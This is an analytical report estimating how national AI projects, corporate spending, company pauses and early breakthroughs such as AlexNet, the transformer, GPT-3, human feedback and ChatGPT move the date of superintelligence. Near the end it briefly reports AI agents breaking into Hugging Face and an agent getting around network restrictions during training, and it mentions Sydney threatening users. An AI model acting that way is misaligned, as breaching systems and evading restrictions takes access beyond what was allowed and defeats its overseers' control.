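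They concluded that a national project could bring the growth of compute forward by about two years. That would save only 14 months in the basic case, because two years of fivefold growth gives 25 times the compute but algorithms don't jump ahead as well. The two-year lead also depends on how fast compute would have grown without the project. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, companies would reach a 10,000-fold increase in late 2029 at fourfold growth a year, but by the end of 2028 at the fivefold rate that Epoch AI now measures. At that faster rate, the project would be one year ahead in compute and would save about 7 months.

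Much of the time saved would come from pooling resources. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, saving 6 or 7 months. They also listed reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan could both prompt a national project and cut off its chips, heavy buying would raise prices, and engineers would need a series of trial runs before training anything so large.

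### What company spending has changed

The largest American technology companies are spending about 2% of US GDP on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is two and a half times the Apollo program's share at its peak. Fitzgerald puts the planned 2026 spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion, and thinks it is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows itself down.

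Another $244 billion from the government would add a third to this year's total spending. Even if it bought a third more compute, it would save less than six weeks. Giving it all to one company would save more time. Google, for example, plans to spend about $200 billion, so the grant would more than double its budget and save about three and a half months, provided that other buyers gave up the compute Google bought with it.

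Some private sites are approaching the scale that seemed to need a government. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site could do about 7% of the computation for Berg and Ho's national training run in 100 days. SpaceX is aiming much higher, at 13 gigawatts by the same date. Gulf News reports that it had 1.7 gigawatts on 30 September 2026, so its capacity would have to grow more than sevenfold in 15 months. But even at half its target, SpaceX would have nearly as much power as Berg and Ho thought a national project would need.

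A state's remaining advantage is that it can force companies to pool their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that a lot of AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so there is plenty to pool. But the laboratories' share is growing, so the later a merger happens, the less it would multiply the leader's compute. The same analysis warns that with spending near $1 trillion a year, faster growth in total compute would require dramatic changes to the economy.

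### What governments have started

The Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that after a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, said the mission was "limited by funding".

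The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year, most of them small. After several delays, officials showed the mission's software platform in a pre-recorded video in July, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The platform gives scientists access to existing frontier models, so Genesis mainly spreads the use of AI and does little to advance it. If the whole $5 billion were spent on chips, in addition to what the four firms already spend, superintelligence would arrive about a day sooner.

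Tax policy leaves developers with more money. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) says that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. The institute campaigns against the AI build-out, and the companies might have spent just as much without the tax breaks. The $50 billion equals about a tenth of their planned 2026 spending, and even if they put all of it into compute, it would save about two weeks.

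In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres and to open federal land to them. AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, reports that the Energy Department has asked for proposals for sites including Paducah, Kentucky. Asking for proposals is an early step, and a president has little say over the state permits and local objections that hold up projects on private land. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus cluster on a private site in just over four months. SpaceX uses gas turbines to get around grid limits, but it is under orders to retire its last temporary ones in Southaven, Mississippi, by July 2027.

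China's government has a larger direct role. Since 2022 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has steered data centres towards eight national hubs, several of them in inland regions with cheap power. In January 2025 the government set up a 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) AI investment fund, and in November the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips. Chatham House puts China's expected AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion, which is what four American firms spent in about six weeks of the third quarter of 2026.

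China's push has had mixed results. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local officials had encouraged building without ensuring that anyone needed the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has the electricity and the public money, but export controls and the limits of its own factories restrict its supply of good chips. Chinese developers are behind, so a successful push would narrow the American lead before it brought the first superintelligence any closer, unless it frightened the Americans into going faster.

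By October 2025, the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", which offer researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers. The most powerful of these, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans for several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, but it had not opened the formal competition for them by the end of that year. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, already has more than 220,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The European machines are too small to change the date of superintelligence, though they may matter for European science and independence.

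Gulf states can offer American developers the quick access to power and money that they lack. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the total, due in 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. By comparison, SpaceX alone planned to add 660,000 Nvidia chips in 2026. Gulf data centres also buy from the same chip factories as everyone else, so they add to total compute only when a lack of power is holding developers back. War could also delay Gulf projects. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a war that delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half would drop the country to fourth place among the sites compared.

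### One project or several companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the American security services would become heavily involved in building advanced AI around 2026 or 2027. The government had not started such a project by December 2026. Chatham House finds that companies still make the main decisions under partnerships such as Genesis and Stargate, a privately financed data-centre venture announced at the White House.

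The main argument that centralising would speed up development is that it would pool companies' resources. Companies now run many of the same experiments in secret, and a single project could share the results and train on everyone's data. If combining their methods raised efficiency by half, it would save almost two months on top of the 6 or 7 saved by merging their chips. A government could also order suppliers to serve the project first.

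The other common argument for a government push is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Better security would help the United States keep its lead, but it wouldn't speed up American researchers and could easily slow them down. Many are foreign citizens who would have trouble getting a security clearance. Researchers with a clearance might have to work in separate groups, unable to discuss problems with colleagues who could solve them.

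Government purchasing is also slow. The Pentagon asked for bids on a $10 billion cloud computing contract called JEDI in July 2018, chose Microsoft in October 2019, and cancelled the contract in July 2021 after losing bidders sued. The process took three years, as long as the entire remaining wait in the illustrative case. With emergency powers, officials could skip some of these steps, but they would still have to merge rival companies with different software, chips and managers.

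The loss of competition might slow a merged project the most. Companies now rush partly because a rival could release a better model next month, and researchers with an unpopular idea can take it to another laboratory. A merger that multiplied compute by five would save 7 months if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, but only 2 months if secrecy and the loss of rivalry reduced that gain to a doubling. If the yearly gain fell below about 1.75-fold, the project would finish later than the companies would have on their own. A six-month interruption at the start would also cancel nearly all the benefit.

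*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* points out that governments depend on electricity, steel and computing for military power but mostly buy them as customers, because nationalising whole industries is costly and unnecessary. A commenter replied that frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons, because it needs huge clusters and secret algorithms that a state can control, just as it can control the enriched uranium needed for a bomb. A state probably could take control, but that doesn't mean it would build superintelligence faster. Barnett and Scher, who think an American national project would be unacceptably dangerous, list possible hardware and software limits among the obstacles it would face.

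A government interested only in speed would probably leave the companies competing and give them electricity, permits and priority access to scarce equipment. It would give up the 6 or 7 months that merging them might save, but avoid the risk of the merger going badly.

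## How government action compares with the influence of early technical leaders

Researchers and founders changed AI's timeline before any government tried to. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto showed what neural networks could do on cheap graphics chips, and OpenAI later spent heavily on large language models while bigger companies held back. Most of these people had rivals trying similar things, so they may not deserve credit for years of progress.

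### When an early discovery changes the date

Suppose a team finds a better method in 2017 that rivals would have found in 2018. By 2029 developers have the method either way, so the early discovery changes the date of superintelligence only through what people built on it during that extra year, or through the money and talent it attracted sooner. If rivals would never have found the method, the time saved depends on its full gain in efficiency, just as with a one-off boost to compute.

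A one-year lead can therefore save anywhere from no time to a full year. It saves no time if nobody builds on the method in the meantime. If all later work on algorithms would have had to wait for it while compute kept growing, it saves *a*/(*a* + *c*) of a year, or about 5 months in the basic case. If investors would have waited too, it saves the full year. Historical estimates roughly support the 5-month figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites estimates that over about a decade better algorithms added a little more than 4 orders of magnitude to the effective compute of language models, while physical compute added 7. Algorithms account for about 38% of the total, close to the 41% in the basic case.

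The length of a lead is harder to establish, because once a discovery is public, nobody has much reason to make it again. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

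But Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list like that can't show how common simultaneous discovery is. Studies of scientists and of protein research suggest that rivals make the discovery first in only 2 to 3% of projects. If that were the chance of rediscovery each year, more than half of all discoveries would still have no second discoverer after 20 years. Important ideas attract more competition, and at a 10% chance a year, only 12% would still have no second discoverer after 20 years.

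Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are the ones whose importance people recognise only afterwards. For example, Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw what penicillin mould did to bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Most computer scientists had little faith in neural networks before 2012, whereas by 2022 several large companies were building chatbots. Technical leaders therefore probably had more influence in the earlier period.

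### From graphics chips to ChatGPT

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network, now known as AlexNet, on two gaming graphics cards. It won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their nearest rivals were Dan Cireșan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, who had already trained similar networks on graphics chips and won a traffic-sign contest with one in August 2011.

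So the method itself didn't depend on the Toronto group. The group contributed a result on a much harder test, which other researchers couldn't dismiss, and Google bought its start-up within months. ImageNet ran every year, so another team could well have produced such a result by 2013 or 2014. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the time gained. A lead of one to two years would have saved 5 to 10 months if only algorithmic progress had otherwise been delayed, and up to two years if investment had been delayed as well. Many other groups soon improved on AlexNet. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites research finding that by 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less compute.

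Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017. Its central idea is attention, which lets a model weigh how much each part of a text matters to the word it is processing. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues in Montreal had introduced attention in 2014. A month before the transformer appeared, a Facebook team published a translation model that also used attention and could also learn from all the words of a sentence at once. Older designs had to process words in order, which made poor use of graphics chips.

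The transformer is the easiest of these advances to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that it cut compute needs 7.2-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Because compute also grows, that gain is worth about 9 months in the basic case, with a range of 5 to 17. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the gain at 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A 352-fold gain would be worth 26 months, but that figure is extrapolated from very small experiments.

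These figures all assume that nobody else would ever have found an equally good design, which is hard to believe because the Facebook team was so close. If one had arrived a year later, the saving would be nearer 5 months.

Google also chose to publish the transformer, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. Publication probably sped up the development of language models more than it restrained any company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that, in its model, complete and immediate publication slows companies to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none can get ahead of the others. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and in 2017 there was little race to slow.

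OpenAI's bet on scale is the most likely of these cases to have saved a year or more. GPT-3, published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, the previous largest comparable model. Training a model with ten times the parameters on the same amount of text takes ten times the compute, which is about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year. Huawei and its partners announced a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3. Its developers had seen OpenAI's results, so a rival without those results would probably have taken longer.

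Like OpenAI, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu noticed that larger models improve predictably, and they published evidence of it in December 2017. But OpenAI's leaders, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, were willing to spend millions of dollars on the idea before Google did so on the same scale, even though Google had more chips and had invented the transformer. If OpenAI's lead was one to two years, it saved 5 to 10 months through algorithms alone. The total saving is probably higher, because GPT-3's success persuaded other companies to spend.

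By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its rivals were much closer. Google had demonstrated its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021 but given few people access. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it. Claude came out on 14 March 2023, the same day as OpenAI's more capable GPT-4. ChatGPT's lead was therefore about 15 weeks, or more if its release led competitors to move faster.

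### The dispute over human feedback

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model to give answers people prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wanted to make AI safer, but critics said he had mainly made it more profitable.

Christiano (2023) defended the work by arguing that developers could get nearly the same commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody else would have developed human feedback once it became valuable enough. In a note he added later, he guessed that he had sped AI up by a few tenths of a percent over those years and had brought powerful AI closer by only days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

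Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the discussion under Christiano's post. He thought ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback. He also doubted that others would have developed the method soon. The only other company he knew of with its own system was Anthropic, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind had described a chatbot trained this way, Sparrow, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, so Sparrow is only weak evidence of independent discovery.

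Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because the public had underestimated language models. He thought people would have found out how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. It therefore made more sense to him to ask how much sooner ChatGPT had brought investment than how much investment it had created.

Christiano and Habryka reached fairly similar estimates of how long cancelling the release of ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka guessed that the world invested $200 to $500 billion a year in AI, broadly defined, so $10 billion of new money was an increase of 2 to 5%. His estimate was higher because he thought this money was three to five times as effective as the average AI investment, and because ChatGPT might have made the race between Google and Microsoft much fiercer.

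For a one-off boost, the arithmetic supports Christiano's side, since adding 2 to 5% to compute saves only 3 to 7 days. Even if each extra dollar has three to five times the effect, the saving is only about 1 to 4 weeks, so most of Habryka's estimate has to come from the race. His upper figure of 16 weeks would also require almost all later progress to have depended on ChatGPT throughout its 15-week lead.

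Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, does little to settle the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano, because neither knew how Microsoft had trained it. Soon after its release in February 2023, it was insulting and threatening users. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had skipped human feedback, and concluded that no company could sell a chatbot without it. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained the model badly, since earlier models without human feedback had not repeated themselves the way Sydney did.

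ChatGPT may also have made government limits more likely. One participant in the discussion suggested early on that a sudden run of AI products could frighten the public into supporting regulation. Governments met at Bletchley 11 months after ChatGPT's release. If public alarm about chatbots eventually contributes to a halt of even one year, ChatGPT will have delayed superintelligence on balance.

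### Whether individual leaders matter

The influence of technical leaders such as Hinton and Altman is hard to measure, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without them and technical leaders don't leave their posts at random. For heads of government, some deaths in office come close to an experiment. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations because economic trouble might cause them. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after.

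Growth changed significantly more after these deaths than at other times, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, which suggests that leaders make a difference. Jones and Olken calculated that replacing a leader with one who is one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. When they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the deaths, the effect disappeared, as expected if the deaths were the cause.

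The effect came from autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected none in democracies, and the effect was strongest for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) has since challenged part of this. It found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth, and that leaders in non-democratic countries were no more likely to have one than leaders in democracies.

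Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test. They repeatedly shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and checked whether the true order explained growth better than the shuffled ones. It did, and by a wider margin in autocracies. When they applied the test to companies, they found little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance.

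A leader has to shift a whole economy to affect growth, so changing one policy, such as a limit on training runs, is easier. Jones and Olken found changes in inflation after autocrats died, which suggests that individuals influence particular policies. Their results also suggest that Xi Jinping's personal opinion of superintelligence may matter more than an American president's, since Congress, courts and elections restrain a president much more.

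The finding on chief executives is a reason not to give founders too much credit, but it concerns the performance of ordinary firms, and OpenAI in 2019 was a small laboratory choosing what to research. If individuals matter most where few institutions restrain them, early technical leaders were well placed to have influence. The Toronto group could enter a contest without anyone's permission, while Amodei now has public shareholders.

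Losing a technical leader doesn't necessarily slow the work, either. Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT within two years, and Anthropic, which he co-founded, became one of its main rivals.

### What technical leaders can do now

In 2026 the leading companies began to slow themselves down for short periods. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its latest models' pre-release reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during a training run, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. It set no restart date.

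Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks came in November. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times. He added that Anthropic could wait longer if its safety and security work fell short.

Amodei's remark also implies that the leading company can't delay the frontier by more than its lead over its nearest rival, however long it stops. A six-week pause may delay the frontier by six weeks if the rival is three months behind, but by only two if the rival is two weeks behind. One company can therefore delay the frontier by a few months at most.

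Anthropic's six-week wait will probably delay superintelligence by less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. If training compute alone stops growing for six weeks, the delay is under four weeks in the basic case, and new chips that arrive during the pause reduce it further.

Rivals might slow down too, which would make a company's restraint more effective. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow only partway when one laboratory adopts the safer pace, and their response depends on how the rewards of winning are divided. Private development also makes a joint pause harder to maintain because a company that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rivals respond, as in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

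If all the leading American companies paused together, they would gain about as much time as a US government order would, up to a year before China caught up. Their chief executives could start such a pause without waiting for Congress, but they have no legal way to force an unwilling company to join.

### The two kinds of influence compared

The table shows how far each action moves the date of the first superintelligence. Its calculated figures use the basic case, and "confidence" means confidence in the size of the shift rather than the chance that leaders take the action.

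| Action | Central estimate | Range | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks on graphics chips, 2012 | 5 to 10 months sooner | 0 to 2 years | Calculated from rivals' dates | Low |
| The transformer, 2017 | 5 months sooner | 0 to 26 months | Calculated from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Low |
| OpenAI's bet on scale, to 2020 | About 1 year sooner | 5 months to 2 years | Calculated from rivals' dates | Low |
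| Human feedback, 2017–2020 | Days sooner | Days to 2 months | Christiano; upper end from Habryka's figures | Low |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | About 1 month sooner | 1 to 16 weeks | Christiano and Habryka | Low |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026 | Under 1 month later | 0 to 6 weeks | Calculated from Amodei's announcement | Moderate |
| A US national AI project | 7 months sooner | Some delay to 14 months sooner | Calculated from Berg and Ho | Low |
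| US chip controls on China | Almost no change | Slightly sooner or later | Calculated from compute shares | Moderate |
| A US limit without China | Less than 1 year later | 0 to 12 months | AI Futures Project | Low |
| A worldwide freeze on compute | 4 years later | 7 months to 8 years | Calculated from growth rates | Low |
| A worldwide halt that holds | 10 years later | Years to decades | AI Futures Project | Moderate |

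The rows for the early advances can't simply be added together. GPT-3 used the transformer, and both relied on the interest in neural networks that followed AlexNet, so a delay to one would have changed the others. The size of each contribution also depends on the order in which one imagines removing them. The central estimates for the four main cases add up to about two years, which is only a reasonable guess at their combined effect.

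Credit is also hard to assign for human feedback. Christiano objected that people attribute so much to each famous product that the effects add up to more than the total variation in AI investment. He then corrected himself, because independent influences partly cancel out, and their typical combined effect is the square root of the sum of their squares. If 100 independent influences each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical combined swing is $100 billion, not $1 trillion. Many people can therefore each have a noticeable influence without anyone controlling the outcome.

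A national project would probably speed up progress by about as much as one of the larger early advances did, at a far higher cost. The Toronto group used two graphics cards that sold for around $500 each, and GPT-3's final training run cost millions of dollars, whereas Berg and Ho's project would spend $244 billion a year. A limit imposed by the United States alone would slow progress by roughly the same amount. A worldwide halt that held for ten years would have several times the effect of all the early advances together. But such a deal is unlikely, and after accounting for those odds, the average delay is at most two years, no more than the early leaders may already have taken off the timeline.

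Founders who wanted to speed up AI had more leverage early on than presidents have now, largely because so much of the work was still ahead. In the illustrative case, superintelligence arrives about 17 years after AlexNet. Raising the pace of progress by 5% from 2012 onward would have saved nearly 10 months. The same increase today, with three years left, would save less than two months.

None of those founders could have stopped the field. If Hinton's group had given up in 2011, the researchers in Lugano would have continued, and if OpenAI had never trained GPT-3, Google would still have had the chips to train a similar model later. The presidents of the United States and China can halt most frontier work if they act together, which gives them more power to delay superintelligence than any technical leader has had.

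Governments also had early influence, though they could hardly have known how to use it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives public money, began funding a neural network programme under Hinton in 2004, when few others would. If that support kept his group working until 2012, a small grant may have brought superintelligence months closer. The $5 billion Genesis Mission would bring it about a day closer, even if all the money went on chips.
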